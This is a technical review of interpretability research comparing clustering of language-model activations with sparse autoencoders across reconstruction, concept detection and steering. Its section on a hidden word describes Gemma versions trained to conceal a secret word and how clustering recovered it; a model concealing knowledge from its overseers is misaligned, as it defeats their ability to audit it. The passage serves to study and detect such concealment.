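In early 2025, Stefan Heimersheim, then at Apollo Research, posted a weekend experiment in *StefanHex's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. He ran k-means with 4,096 and 16,384 clusters on 512-dimensional residual-stream activations from Pythia-70M, a small language model, and compared the results with public SAEs that had the same numbers of features.

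The first version of the post claimed that k-means explained up to 90% of the variance and that only SAEs with more than 100 active features could match it. Readers found two mistakes. Heimersheim had measured the total variance from zero instead of from the mean, and correcting this lowered his k-means figures by 3 to 8 percentage points. The more important mistake was that he had taken the SAE scores from a website that used a different formula for variance explained.

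The other formula divides each activation's squared error by its squared distance from the mean and averages the ratios, instead of dividing the total squared error by the total squared distance. This makes activations close to the mean count for more. Suppose one activation has a squared distance of 100 from the mean and a squared error of 10, and another has a squared distance of 1 and a squared error of 0.9. The usual formula gives a variance explained of 0.89, and the other gives 0.50.

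With the usual formula for both methods, k-means explained 72% to 87% of the variance, similar to the basic SAEs but less than the better ones, which often exceeded 90%. Heimersheim also tried keeping the top principal components exactly and clustering the rest, while holding the total number of vectors constant. The table shows the results for 16,384 vectors.

| Principal components kept | Variance explained, layer 3 | Variance explained, layer 4 |
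|---|---|---|
| 0 (k-means alone) | 87.4% | 75.1% |
| 10 | 90.1% | 78.8% |
| 50 | 93.2% | 84.0% |
| 100 | 95.0% | 87.7% |
| 200 | 97.0% | 92.5% |
| 500 | 99.99% | 99.97% |

The last row is nearly perfect only because 500 components cover almost all of a 512-dimensional space. In the more informative middle rows, PCA and k-means did about as well as the basic SAEs, although neither assumes sparse features.

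Adding clusters reduced the error much less than adding components did. Going from 4,096 clusters to 16,384 removed 12% of the remaining error at layer 3 and 11% at layer 4. If that rate continued, k-means would need about 200,000 clusters to explain 90% of the variance at layer 3, and roughly 700 million at layer 4.

Heimersheim concluded that the corrected result was evidence neither for nor against SAEs. When he plotted accuracy against L0 on a logarithmic scale, the clusters and the SAEs lay roughly on one line, with k-means about where an SAE with one active feature would be expected.

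Josh Engels, one of the readers who had found the mistakes, could not fully reproduce the Pythia figures and got 60%. On GPT-2, with 3,072 clusters, he found that k-means explained about 87% of the variance and an SAE with 32 active features explained about 95%. He also recalled that an SAE with four active features had done about as well as k-means. If that SAE also had 3,072 features, it needed about 42 bits to identify the four active ones, plus their four coefficients, while k-means needed fewer than 12 bits for its cluster label. He warned that he had not yet checked his code.

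In another reply, a commenter doubted that clusters would do as well in larger models, arguing that features in small models are mostly about single tokens, whereas an activation in a larger model may belong to several clusters at once. This is plausible, but experiments on models as small as Pythia-70M and GPT-2 can't settle it.

In a reply, Heimersheim reported that k-means on random data tentatively explained 70% to 85% of the variance, about the same as for real activations, but he told readers not to trust the number because he hadn't checked the code. If the number is right, the random data cannot have come from a Gaussian with equal variance in every direction. Encoding points from such a Gaussian in d dimensions with b bits each leaves at least 2<sup>−2b/d</sup> of the variance unexplained. For 16,384 centroids (14 bits) and 512 dimensions, this is 0.963, so the centroids could explain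 at most 3.7% of the variance in new data.

Random data could score 70% or more if a few directions held most of the variance, as they do in many real models. K-means would score well by placing its centroids along those directions, even if the data had no separate groups. A proper control would be to run k-means on Gaussian data with the same covariance as the real activations. Only the improvement over that score would be a sign of further structure.

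These results are preliminary because the experiment covered two layers of one very small model, and Heimersheim suspected that the SAEs were weak.

### Mixtures of factor analysers and SAEs

In a larger comparison, Shafran and colleagues reconstructed each of 10 million activations from Wikipedia text with their mixtures of factor analysers (MFAs), with k-means and with SAEs from two public collections, Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. The table gives the mean squared error per dimension, where lower is better. Activations differ in scale between layers, so the numbers are comparable only within a column.

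| Method | Gemma-2-2B, layer 6 | Gemma-2-2B, layer 18 | Llama-3.1-8B, layer 8 | Llama-3.1-8B, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-means, 1,000 clusters | 1.530 | 7.629 | 0.007 | 0.086 |
| K-means, 8,000 clusters | 1.265 | 6.622 | 0.006 | 0.074 |
| K-means, 32,000 clusters | 1.104 | 5.966 | 0.005 | 0.066 |
| MFA, 1,000 components | 1.098 | 5.430 | 0.005 | 0.064 |
| MFA, 8,000 components | 0.896 | 4.678 | 0.004 | 0.051 |
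| MFA, 32,000 components | 0.800 | 4.477 | 0.004 | 0.045 |
| SAE | 0.592 | 4.595 | 0.023 | 0.038 |

With the same number of clusters, k-means has 1.3 to 1.5 times the error of the MFA, so adding ten local directions to each cluster removes roughly a quarter to a third of the error. If activations within a cluster varied equally in every direction, ten of Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would account for only 0.4% of that variation. The much larger reduction is strong evidence that individual clusters are stretched along some directions, although a small part of it could come from the MFA dividing activations into clusters differently.

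An MFA with 1,000 components preserves at least as much of an activation as k-means with 32,000 clusters at all four layers, to the precision reported. It stores 11,000 vectors, about a third as many as k-means.

In Shafran and colleagues' table, the largest MFA has an error about 3% lower than the SAE's at layer 18 of Gemma. At layer 8 of Llama, every MFA and every k-means clustering has a lower error than the SAE. These results contradict their statement that SAEs have the lower error "across all settings".

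I would not count the Llama exception as a win for clustering, because the gap is suspiciously large. The SAE's error there is more than three times that of k-means with 1,000 clusters, which describes each activation with only 10 bits. A working SAE with many active features should do better. A mismatch between the SAE and the test activations seems more likely, perhaps in how the two were scaled or in how the SAE handles enormous first-token activations. The Gemma exception is better evidence that a large MFA can sometimes match an SAE.

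At the other two layers, the largest MFA's error is higher than the SAE's, by 35% at layer 6 of Gemma and 18% at layer 22 of Llama. Shafran and colleagues expected a gap because an MFA is limited to one component per activation. The table doesn't list L0 for the SAEs, so it doesn't show how much longer their descriptions are than the MFA's.

### What 203 regions preserve

Rumbelow ran exemplar partitioning through SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs, using a dictionary of 203 regions from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Each reconstruction was the nearest region's direction, scaled by a free coefficient.

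| Measure | Region means | Exemplars |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.531 | 0.496 |
| Cosine similarity to the original | 0.703 | 0.652 |
| Language-model loss score | 0.524 | 0.455 |

SAEBench computes the loss score by replacing the real activation with its reconstruction and measuring how well the language model still predicts the next token. A score of 1 means the predictions are as good as with the real activation, and 0 means they are no better than with the activation removed.

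A score of 0.524 means that the model retains far less than half of its ability, because a score of zero corresponds to removing a whole layer's activations, which ruins the model. Suppose the average loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct token, is 2.5 normally and 12 with the activations removed. A score of 0.524 then corresponds to a loss of 7.0, and the typical probability of the correct token would fall from 8% to 0.09%.

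Rumbelow's table includes no trained SAE, so it can't be used to measure how far the regions fall behind one. The variance explained is also hard to compare with Heimersheim's k-means figures. The models and numbers of clusters differ, and when Heimersheim checked the SAEBench code in 2025, the code calculated a ratio for each activation and then averaged the ratios.

Rumbelow also tested how well a classifier can use region membership alone to predict properties of a text, such as the author's profession, the sentiment or the programming language. A second classifier received the average of the full activations and reached an accuracy of 0.959.

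| Regions | Accuracy relative to full activations |
|---|---|
| 203 | 82% |
| 1,193 | 85% |
| 5,129 | 89% |
| 20,295 | 90.5% |

With 203 regions, the accuracy was 0.786. Dividing this by the accuracy with the full activations overstates how much the regions preserve, because guessing also scores well above zero. If half of the texts in each task have the property, guessing is right 50% of the time, and 203 regions keep about 62% of the full activations' advantage over guessing, while 20,295 regions keep about 80%.

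A region label carries at most 7.7 bits per token, but the classifier uses the labels of a whole text. The counts for a text of 128 tokens could in principle carry about 310 bits. The test is therefore better evidence of how well the labels identify a passage's subject or style than of how well they describe a single activation. Rumbelow also cautions that keeping 90.5% of the accuracy doesn't mean keeping 90.5% of the information.

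When Rumbelow restricted each classifier to its single most useful input, the regions scored 0.641 and the full activations 0.652. This near-tie is weak evidence for regions, because a single coordinate of the residual stream is a low baseline. With only five inputs each, the full activations did much better than the regions, scoring 0.780 against 0.708.

### Why low error does not identify the network's own units

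Heimersheim once considered the high variance explained by SAEs fairly solid evidence that activations are sums of sparse features. His k-means result undermines that inference, because k-means explained almost as much variance as the basic SAEs without ever adding features together.

Many different descriptions can reconstruct the same activations equally well. In the earlier colour example, dictionaries of 19, 30 and 200 directions all reconstructed every activation perfectly, but each gave a different set of units. The 512 principal components of Pythia-70M would also give perfect reconstructions, and so would any rotation of them.

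Concepts represented along a curve pose a similar problem. Directions that tile a circle can reconstruct it well, but the list of directions doesn't show that they form a circle. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry* makes the related criticism that SAEs miss the overall geometry that networks use.

Squared error also favors methods that reproduce whatever varies most, whether or not the network uses it. A method can therefore explain much of the variance by reproducing numbers that barely matter, such as the dominant dimensions of GPT-2 and XLNet. It can also omit something important with almost no increase in error. If a yes-or-no property determines the next word but accounts for 1% of the variance, a description that leaves it out can still explain 99%.

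The loss score addresses this second problem because it measures the effect on predictions. It doesn't address the first, because a rotated copy of the activations would also get a perfect score. A method can therefore preserve information without dividing it up the way the network does. In Rumbelow's results, region means reconstructed activations better than exemplars did, but exemplars gave a slightly more accurate classifier (0.786 against 0.773).

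Elsewhere in *StefanHex's Shortform*, Heimersheim argues that interpretability should look for the units the model computes with. He wants these units to be a property of the weights, recognisable without the full dataset, and leaves open whether SAE features qualify. The same question applies to clusters, since both methods learn from a sample of text and their results could partly reflect that text.

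Heimersheim suggests nudging activations in various directions and measuring how strongly the model responds. A mentee of his summarised the responses by an exponent that equals 2 when the model treats no direction as special. SAE directions, and directions that researchers use to steer models, gave about 2.3, while principal components and random directions showed no such effect. This is some evidence that SAE directions have a real connection to the model's computation. But Heimersheim expected a higher exponent for the model's true features, based on toy models, and a search for directions that maximise the exponent found pathological ones.

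## Whether clusters and dictionary features match recognisable concepts

Clusters and dictionary features can reconstruct activations accurately without matching concepts that a person recognises. Researchers test for this match separately, usually by collecting passages that fall in a cluster or activate a feature and asking a person or a language model what the passages have in common. The result depends heavily on how the researchers choose the passages and what they count as a match.

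### Clusters of BERT activations

Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, asked people to interpret clusters of BERT activations. They took 250,000 sentences of news text, removed function words such as "the", and kept only words that occurred two to ten times, which left about 210,000 tokens. Their clustering method starts with each activation in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters that add least to the squared error when combined. They stopped at 1,000 clusters, a number they chose by trial because the elbow method and the silhouette gave unreliable results.

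Three annotators read 279 randomly chosen clusters from BERT's last layer and judged 243 of them (87%) meaningful. Their agreement was 0.61, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. One cluster held percentages, and its neighbour in the tree held sums of money. Others held places in Germany or superlatives ending in "-est". The clusters do more than reproduce BERT's vocabulary. The average cluster has about 210 tokens and no word contributes more than ten of them, so it must contain at least 21 different words.

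However, the definition of "meaningful" was generous. Any shared spelling, grammar, sentence position or meaning was enough, and the annotators had no artificial groups of words for comparison. People are good at finding patterns, so some of the 243 groups might reflect the annotators' interpretation more than what the network learned.

Standard linguistic categories matched far fewer clusters. Dalvi and colleagues counted a match if at least 90% of a cluster's tokens had the same label. Of the 1,000 clusters, 30% matched a part of speech, 23% matched a pattern of capital letters, and no other set of categories matched more than 10%. A cluster narrower than a category still counts as a match, so about 70% of the clusters must mix parts of speech. Merging the parts of speech into nine broad ones raised the share of matches to 50%. The remaining clusters presumably follow topic, spelling or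 something else that cuts across grammar.

This kind of clustering needs about 400 gigabytes of memory for 200,000 activations. In *Scaling up Discovery of Latent Concepts in Deep NLP Models*, Hawasly, Dalvi and Durrani (2024) found that k-means was much more efficient and, by their own measures, preserved the quality of the concepts. This let them apply the approach to larger language models and to whole phrases. *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (2026) proposes another replacement, vector quantisation, which learns a list of vectors and represents each activation by one of them.

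### Parts of photographs

Earlier research on image networks compared clustering with additive methods, and clustering did worse. In *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020) studied ResNet50, which classifies photographs. For one class of image at a time, they used k-means, PCA or non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) to describe a late layer's activations with 5 to 50 concepts. They then replaced the activations with reconstructions built from these concepts and checked whether the network still chose the same class. PCA preserved the network's choices best, NMF came close, and k-means did worst. The researchers attribute the k-means result to its use of a single vector to represent each activation.

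Zhang and colleagues also tested whether people could recognise the concepts. Each participant saw a photograph with one part highlighted, picked the matching concept from five candidates, and described each candidate in one or two words. A concept that different people describe in similar words is probably easy to interpret. The researchers conclude that NMF gave the most interpretable concepts of the three methods. This supports the view that activations are sums of concepts, but the result is for NMF rather than an SAE, and for photographs of one known class, which contain only a handful of parts, such as eyes and ears. A language model's activations cover a much wider range of subjects.

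### Real sets and decoys

The study that used simple clustering to split activations from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct into a tree of clusters included artificial groups, which the BERT study lacked. It compared the clusters with the 65,536 features of a public SAE for the same layer. For each cluster, it collected the 20 passages whose activations were most similar to the centroid, and for each feature, the 20 passages with the highest coefficients. Each passage was one marked token with up to 25 tokens on either side.

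In each trial, another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, received two sets of 20 passages. The real set came from a single cluster or feature, and the decoy set had one passage from each of 20 others. The model had to pick the real set, so guessing would be right half the time. Over 500 trials for each setting, it was right about 97% of the time for clusters and 79% for features. If the model always recognised a coherent set and guessed otherwise, these scores would mean that 94% of the clusters and 58% of the features were coherent.

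The difference is too large to be chance, but the cluster examples were selected far more strictly than the SAE feature examples. With 64 clusters, each cluster's 20 passages were the best 0.01% of about 161,000 candidates. The study estimates that each SAE feature had only about 39 candidates, so its 20 passages were roughly half of everything that activated it and would include many weak activations, which are often hard to interpret. The study offers this as an explanation for the gap.

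The estimate of 39 candidates per feature comes from dividing 2.55 million activations by 65,536 features. If those are activations of whole tokens, the estimate is too low, because many features can be active on one token. With 50 active features per token, for example, the average would be about 1,950, much closer to the roughly 5,000 candidates in each of the 2,048 clusters at the finest level of the tree. Because features are used unevenly, the number of candidates for each tested feature would be more informative than an average.

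A high score may also reflect only the spelling of the marked tokens. A method that grouped tokens by spelling would score close to 100%, because the judge could pick whichever set had the same word marked 20 times. The passages nearest to a centroid may often share a marked word in this way. Comparing the clusters with groups of identical tokens would show how much of the 97% score depends on more than spelling.

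Even a perfect score would apply only to the core of each cluster, since 20 passages are weak evidence about the other 161,000. Sampling at random from the whole cluster, and from the whole range of a feature's coefficients, would make the test harder and fairer. Running the test on an untrained network would too, but the study leaves that for future work.

### The interpretable share of an activation

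Shafran and colleagues asked how much of a single activation a person can interpret. They decomposed 50 activations from The Pile with each method. Their mixture of factor analysers (MFA) gives two parts, the centroid of a component and an offset within it. An SAE gives one part for every active feature. After labelling each part as interpretable or not, they calculated

interpretable share = total length of the interpretable parts / total length of all the parts

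The average score was 0.96 for the MFA and 0.29 for the SAEs. Both sets of scores had a standard deviation of about 0.2 across the 50 activations, so the standard error of each average is only about 0.03. The small sample is therefore less of a problem than the labelling, which used different criteria for the two methods.

An SAE feature passed if its description on Neuronpedia, a public database of features, was related to the passage. A language model judged this, and its agreement with graduate students on 100 cases was 0.61. Graduate students judged the offset within an MFA component by looking at the ten activations in that component nearest to the one in question and the ten furthest from it. The offset passed if the activation shared a concept with the nearest ten that was absent or much weaker in the furthest ten.

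The annotators could look for a shared concept in examples chosen to suit each activation, but they had to judge the SAE feature by a short phrase that a program had written earlier. A sensible feature would fail if its description was poor. To compare the methods fairly, the annotators could have looked at passages with similar coefficients for each SAE feature, and at passages where the feature was inactive.

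The formula also favours the MFA because it measures the centroid from zero, so the centroid's length includes the activations' common offset. If the centroid has length 10 and the local part has length 4, an MFA with an interpretable centroid scores at least 0.71, even if its local part is not interpretable. Most SAEs also add a constant vector to every reconstruction, but the formula leaves it out and counts only their active features.

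A method can have a high share of interpretable descriptions but provide very little information about an activation. For example, a single cluster labelled "English text" would be interpretable for every English passage. An SAE with 50 active features, a quarter of them interpretable, would provide 12 or 13 relevant descriptions of an activation, compared with two from an MFA. The result is good evidence that MFA components are easy to interpret, and that many descriptions in a list of active SAE features won't seem to fit.

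Shafran and colleagues report that 75% of active SAE features were not directly interpretable from the context. The other 25% contributed 29% of the total length, so strongly active features were only slightly more likely to be interpretable than weak ones. Weak activations therefore probably do not fully explain the low score, although they may explain more of the gap in the decoy test.

### Detecting named concepts

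A more practical test is whether a cluster can detect a concept named in advance. Rumbelow used AxBench, a 2025 benchmark with 500 concepts, such as "references to debugging processes and tools". Each concept has 144 training texts and 72 test texts, and half the texts in each set contain the concept.

Rumbelow used each region of the exemplar partitioning (EP) dictionaries from layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B as a detector. A text's score is the highest cosine similarity between any of its token activations and the region's direction. For each concept, Rumbelow chose the region that best separated the training texts and used it on the test texts. The AUROC is the probability that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table shows the average AUROC over the 500 concepts, using either the region's mean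 or its exemplar as the direction.

| Percentile p | Regions | Region means | Exemplars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18,674 | 0.930 | 0.914 |
| 1 | 5,796 | 0.937 | 0.832 |
| 2 | 2,037 | 0.915 | 0.842 |
| 4 | 686 | 0.919 | 0.864 |
| 8 | 226 | 0.889 | 0.866 |

Rumbelow compares the best of these with published scores for other methods.

| Method | How it uses the labelled texts | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
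| ReFT-r1 | Trains an intervention for each concept | 0.965 |
| Linear probe, or difference between means | Fits a direction for each concept | 0.946 |
| EP, best setting | Picks a region | 0.937 |
| Bag of words | Fits a classifier to the words in each text | 0.931 |
| Prompted language model | Doesn't use them | 0.921 |
| SAE, best feature | Picks a feature | 0.911 |
| SAE, feature that supplied the concept | Doesn't use them | 0.755 |

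EP fits no parameters, yet it beats the best SAE baseline by 0.026 and comes within 0.009 of the probe. It built its dictionary from 3.6 million activations, about a thousandth of the 4 billion used to train the SAE.

Rumbelow picked the headline score, the highest of ten, from the test results. Choosing the setting on the training texts would have avoided this. The choice matters little for the comparison with the SAE, because four of the five dictionaries beat 0.911 with region means. It matters more for the comparison with the bag-of-words classifier, which ignores word order and doesn't use activations, because only the best of the ten EP settings beats that classifier, by 0.006. If recognising typical words is nearly enough to score well on AxBench, a high score isn't evidence that a method has found anything more abstract.

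The concepts came from automatic descriptions of SAE features. This ought to favour the SAE, since EP had to find regions for concepts the SAE had already found. It also means the benchmark omits any concept that EP can find and the SAE can't.

In practice, the advantage may be small, because the descriptions seem unreliable. When a concept came from a feature's description, that feature detected it with an average AUROC of only 0.755. The best detector among all roughly 16,000 features averaged 0.911. The low interpretability score for SAEs in the MFA comparison is therefore weaker evidence against them, because it relied on similar descriptions.

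The scoring rule could also explain some of EP's lead. A dictionary feature is inactive on most tokens, so many texts may tie at zero, and the AUROC counts each tie as half a success. A feature that is active on 60% of the texts with the concept and on none of the others scores 0.6 + 0.4/2 = 0.8. Cosine similarity gives every text a graded score, so texts almost never tie. Scoring the SAE's directions by cosine similarity as well would show how much the scoring rule matters.

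That rule also ignores which region a token belongs to. EP's AxBench result therefore shows that clustering can supply good directions for detecting concepts, but not that the regions themselves match the concepts.

### Regions that match a dictionary feature

If EP and SAEs detected the same concepts in the same way, most regions would have a matching feature. Rumbelow checked this at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using an SAE with about 16,000 features and 300,000 to 500,000 tokens of text. For each region's direction and each feature, Rumbelow listed up to 100 of the highest-scoring tokens. The overlap between two lists is

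F1 = 2 × (tokens on both lists) / (sum of the lengths of the lists)

Two lists of 100 tokens that share 50 have an F1 of 0.5, and any score above that counted as a strong match. The table shows the results for region means.

| Regions | Average F1 with the best feature | Regions with a strong match | SAE features with a strong match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 203 | 0.335 | 19.7% | 0.28% |
| 325 | 0.316 | 13.2% | 0.25% |
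| 1,193 | 0.311 | 13.4% | 1.1% |
| 5,129 | 0.300 | 11.5% | 3.3% |
| 20,295 | 0.295 | 10.9% | 6.7% |

At most about one region in five has a close counterpart among the SAE features. Even with 20,295 regions, more than 93% of the features have no counterpart among the regions. With 203 regions, about 40 match 39 different features, so the matches are nearly one to one. With 20,295 regions, about 2,200 match only 1,091 features, so two or more EP regions often correspond to a single SAE feature.

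The test probably underestimates the agreement. Suppose a concept occurs on 2,000 of the tokens, and a region and a feature both detect it perfectly but rank those tokens in unrelated orders. Their top-100 lists would share about five tokens, for an F1 of 0.05. Scores are also limited for rare features, since a feature active on only 20 tokens can't score above 0.33 against a list of 100, even if all 20 are on it.

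Rumbelow warns that a low overlap doesn't show that either method misses concepts the other finds. The lists also rank tokens by similarity to a region's direction, whether or not they belong to the region. Comparing each region's members with all the tokens that activate a feature would better test whether the two methods divide activations in the same way.

### Harmful and harmless requests

Counting words was nearly enough on AxBench, but not when Rumbelow clustered requests to chatbots. The data included 1,176 harmful requests, such as those developers use to test a model's safeguards, and 1,176 harmless ones. Rumbelow used the activation of each request's final token to build a separate EP dictionary at every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, both before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Rumbelow then measured the share of harmful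 requests that fell in regions with no harmless ones.

| Model | Before instruction tuning, highest share | After instruction tuning, highest share |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 23% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53% | 100% |

The harmful and harmless requests came from different collections, so they might differ in style or vocabulary. To test this, Rumbelow ran k-means on weighted counts of words and word pairs, with almost the same number of clusters as at the best layers. Only 27% of harmful requests fell in clusters of their own. Vocabulary alone therefore explains a limited part of the result, but a better measure of style might explain more.

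The regions also followed the request more closely than the reply. The tuned Llama answered 78 of the harmful requests, and 75 of those were in regions containing only harmful requests. For Gemma, it was 32 of 34. So these clusters seem to match something close to "this request is harmful" rather than "this request will be refused". The test didn't include an SAE, so it doesn't show whether a dictionary feature would match the same concept equally well.

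### Finding a hidden word

A stricter test is to look for a concept that a model has been trained not to output. Rumbelow used 21 versions of Gemma-2-9B-it, each trained to give hints in a game about one secret word, such as "gold" or "moon", without outputting it. Rumbelow used only the activations at two formatting tokens at the start of each reply, so none came from the secret word itself.

For each version, the procedure had three steps:

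1. Build an EP dictionary at layer 32 from 500 transcripts of the game.
2. Run the original model on the same transcripts, and keep only the regions that contain activations from the trained version and none from the original.
3. Rank every token in the vocabulary by the cosine similarity between its embedding and the mean of each remaining region.

In 17 of the 21 versions, at least one region had the secret word among its top four tokens, and in 12 of them it ranked first. For "book" and "song", a region's top tokens were related words, such as "novels" and "musicians". The reported 19 out of 21 includes these two. Rumbelow found no such region for "rock" or "salt", even at six other layers.

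The list of regions doesn't depend on the secret, but Rumbelow chose which region to report by looking for the secret in it. Even so, luck is unlikely to explain the 17 exact matches. The largest dictionary had 121 regions and the vocabulary has more than 89,000 tokens, so a random ranking would put the secret among the top four tokens of at least one region less than 1% of the time. "Book" and "song" are weaker evidence, because many words could count as related.

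Someone who doesn't know the secret would have to decide which region to trust. Rumbelow tried choosing the two regions with the largest surplus of activations from the trained version. In 13 of the 21 versions, one of these regions had the secret among its top four tokens. This failed for "cat", "chair", "cloud" and "blue", although other regions on their lists revealed those words.

The choice of layer can matter even more. For "gold", the secret ranked first at layers 32 and 36, but below 20,000th at layer 20 and below 89,000th at layer 40. The number of regions mattered less. On a smaller set of transcripts for "gold", "chair" and "smile", the secret stayed in the top three at two finer resolutions.

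These results show that the trained versions carry information about the secret at tokens that don't contain it, but clustering may not be needed to find that information. Subtracting the original model's average activation from the trained version's and decoding the difference in the same way might also work. Rumbelow reports neither this baseline nor an SAE on the same transcripts.

In a final check, Rumbelow gave the top tokens of the region with the largest surplus to a language model that had to guess the secret word. The tokens improved its guesses for "gold", "smile" and "moon" but worsened them for "chair" and "flag". For "chair", the region's tokens were words like "Sure" and "OK". For "flag", the model often guessed "banner".

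## Changing a network's behaviour with centroids and dictionary directions

A cluster can match a recognisable concept even if the network doesn't use that concept. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, one for the topic of a text and one for the answer to a question, and the later layers use only the second. If topics vary more than answers do, k-means will cluster the activations by topic, but moving an activation from one topic to another won't change the output. GPT-2 and XLNet are close to this case, since the dimensions that dominate the distances between their activations hardly affect their predictions.

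Researchers test whether a network uses a cluster or a dictionary feature by changing an activation while the network runs and looking at the output. In steering, they shift activations towards a concept and check whether the generated text reflects the concept. In an interchange test, they replace part of an activation with the corresponding part of an activation from another input and check whether the answer changes as predicted.

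### Places and directions

The usual way to steer is to add a vector. As *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) sets out, the new activation is

x + αv

where v is a direction for the desired behaviour and α sets the strength. This suits a dictionary feature, which is a direction. A centroid is a place in activation space, so Shafran and colleagues instead move the activation part of the way towards it, which is called interpolation:

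(1 − α)x + αμ

With α = 0 the activation stays where it is, and with α = 1 it becomes the centroid μ.

The choice matters because every centroid includes the large offset that activations share. Suppose the overall mean is (100, 0), the activation is (100, −10) and the centroid is (100, 10).

| Operation | New activation |
|---|---|
| Move halfway to the centroid | (100, 0) |
| Add half of the centroid | (150, −5) |
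| Add half of the difference between the centroid and the overall mean | (100, −5) |

Adding half of the centroid mostly increases the offset, which says nothing about this cluster in particular.

Shafran and colleagues compared the two operations at layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B, using 100 centroids from their largest mixture of factor analysers (MFA) and 100 SAE features. The scores are averages on a 0-to-2 scale that combines relevance to the concept with fluency.

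| Units | Interpolation | Addition |
|---|---|---|
| MFA centroids | 0.24 | 0.124 |
| SAE features | 0.177 | 0.195 |

The difference is almost five standard errors for centroids, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is less than one standard error for SAE features. The researchers say that SAE performance "degraded sharply" with interpolation, but a fall of 0.018 doesn't support that.

They take the centroid result as a sign that centroids represent absolute positions. A little algebra suggests another explanation:

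x + αμ = (1 + α)[(1 − w)x + wμ], where w = α/(1 + α)

Adding a centroid is therefore the same as moving towards it and then stretching the result. For example, adding twice the centroid moves the activation two-thirds of the way there and then triples its length. Each layer rescales its input, so the next layer receives the same vector with or without the stretch. But later layers add their outputs to a stream three times as long, so those outputs have less effect. The stretching alone might explain the lower score. Adding only the centroid's difference from the overall mean would avoid most of the stretching, but the researchers don't report that test.

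The SAE comparison has a similar problem. Interpolating towards a direction with weight α is the same as adding it with strength α/(1 − α) and then shrinking the result. The weights tried for SAE features, 0.3 to 0.7, correspond to strengths of only 0.4 to 2.3, while the additive test used strengths up to 100.

### Directions between centroids

The difference between two centroids is a direction, and adding it to an activation doesn't change the common offset. Difference-in-means, a standard steering method, subtracts the average activation on texts without a concept from the average on texts with it.

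*One Vector or Many?* (2026) describes an extension called CHaRS, which separately clusters the activations with the concept and those without it. It calculates how much of each cluster with the concept to send to each cluster without it. Each cluster with the concept gets its own displacement, from its centroid to a weighted average of the centroids it is sent to. CHaRS adds a weighted sum of these displacements to an activation. With one cluster in each set, the only displacement is the difference between the two means (here pointing away from the concept), so the method reduces to difference-in-means.

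Suppose two equal clusters with the concept lie at 0 and 10 on a line, and two without it lie at 3 and 15. Moving each cluster with the concept to the nearer cluster without it gives displacements of 3 and 5, which average 4. The overall means, 5 and 9, also differ by 4. The average displacement always equals the difference in means if the method uses up every starting cluster and fills every target cluster in proportion to its size. Clustering therefore changes how individual activations are displaced without changing the average displacement.

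*IDEEA* (2026) uses the region only to choose a direction. It pairs clusters from the two sets one-to-one, finds the cluster nearest to the current activation and adds that pair's direction. It does this in selected attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens, rather than in the residual stream.

### Steering towards the centroids of a mixture

In their main steering test, Shafran and colleagues had the language model continue the words "I think that" for up to 50 tokens. For each centroid or feature, they tried a range of strengths and generated eight continuations at each. GPT-4o-mini rated every continuation from 0 to 2, once for how well it fitted the description of the centroid or feature (c) and once for fluency (f). The final score is the harmonic mean, 2cf/(c + f), which is zero if either rating is zero.

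They kept the best strength for each unit. Some SAE features suppress a concept, so they also tried each feature's opposite direction and kept the better result. They tested 250 randomly chosen units of each kind at two layers of each model.

On Gemma-2-2B, the median score for MFA centroids was roughly double that for SAE features. On Llama-3.1-8B it was about a third higher, though layer 8 was an exception and pulled the average down. Increasing the number of components did not consistently improve the scores. MFA centroids also beat difference-in-means in most settings. Putting a sentence naming the concept at the start of the prompt did better than all three, as did the supervised method ReFT-r1.

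The gain came from relevance, since fluency was usually a little lower. The table gives average fluency at the best strength.

| Method | Gemma, layer 6 | Gemma, layer 18 | Llama, layer 8 | Llama, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFA, 1,000 components | 0.869 | 0.897 | 0.935 | 0.954 |
| MFA, 32,000 components | 0.841 | 0.855 | 0.912 | 0.892 |
| SAE | 0.967 | 1.004 | 0.938 | 0.962 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.927 | 0.958 | 0.933 | 0.863 |
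| Prompting | 1.010 | 1.010 | 0.995 | 0.995 |

The doubling on Gemma warrants some caution. In the smaller comparison at layer 18, the average was 0.24 for centroids and 0.195 for SAE features, a gain of only 23%. A median and an average can differ this much when a few units steer well and most hardly steer at all. Both averages are also low on a scale that goes up to 2.

The two methods also steered towards different concepts. The descriptions of SAE features came from Neuronpedia, and the concept-detection results suggest that such descriptions are often poor. A feature that reliably changes the text in a way its description doesn't mention would score close to zero. Difference-in-means avoids this problem because its directions are computed from texts written to fit the descriptions. But its concepts still came from SAE features, and some of these may be harder to work into a sentence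 after "I think that" than the broad themes of many MFA components. Testing every method on the same list of concepts would show whether this difference affected the results.

The factor directions inside a component can also steer the model. Shafran and colleagues add them to activations because they describe offsets from a centroid. In Gemma, moving towards a centroid about sleep made words such as "apnea" and "sleepless" more likely. Adding one of its factor directions favoured words about sleep disorders, while adding another favoured forms of "sleep", such as "slept" and "sleeps". A centroid for rooms had separate directions for theatres, casinos and restaurants. These directions often worked on activations from outside the component's region too. Shafran and colleagues offer these examples only as illustrations, since the individual directions within a component's subspace are not unique.

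### Swapping part of an activation

Steering can force an activation to values the network would never produce. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark based on interchange tests, which use only values that the network computed for another input.

One task, RAVEL, concerns facts about cities. Suppose the model is completing "Paris is on the continent of". The researcher also runs the model on a text about Tokyo, takes the part of that run's activation that supposedly holds the continent, and puts it into the Paris run. The answer should change to Asia. If the question is about the language of Paris, the same swap should leave the answer as French. Half the questions ask about the swapped attribute and half about another, so a swap that does nothing is right about half the time.

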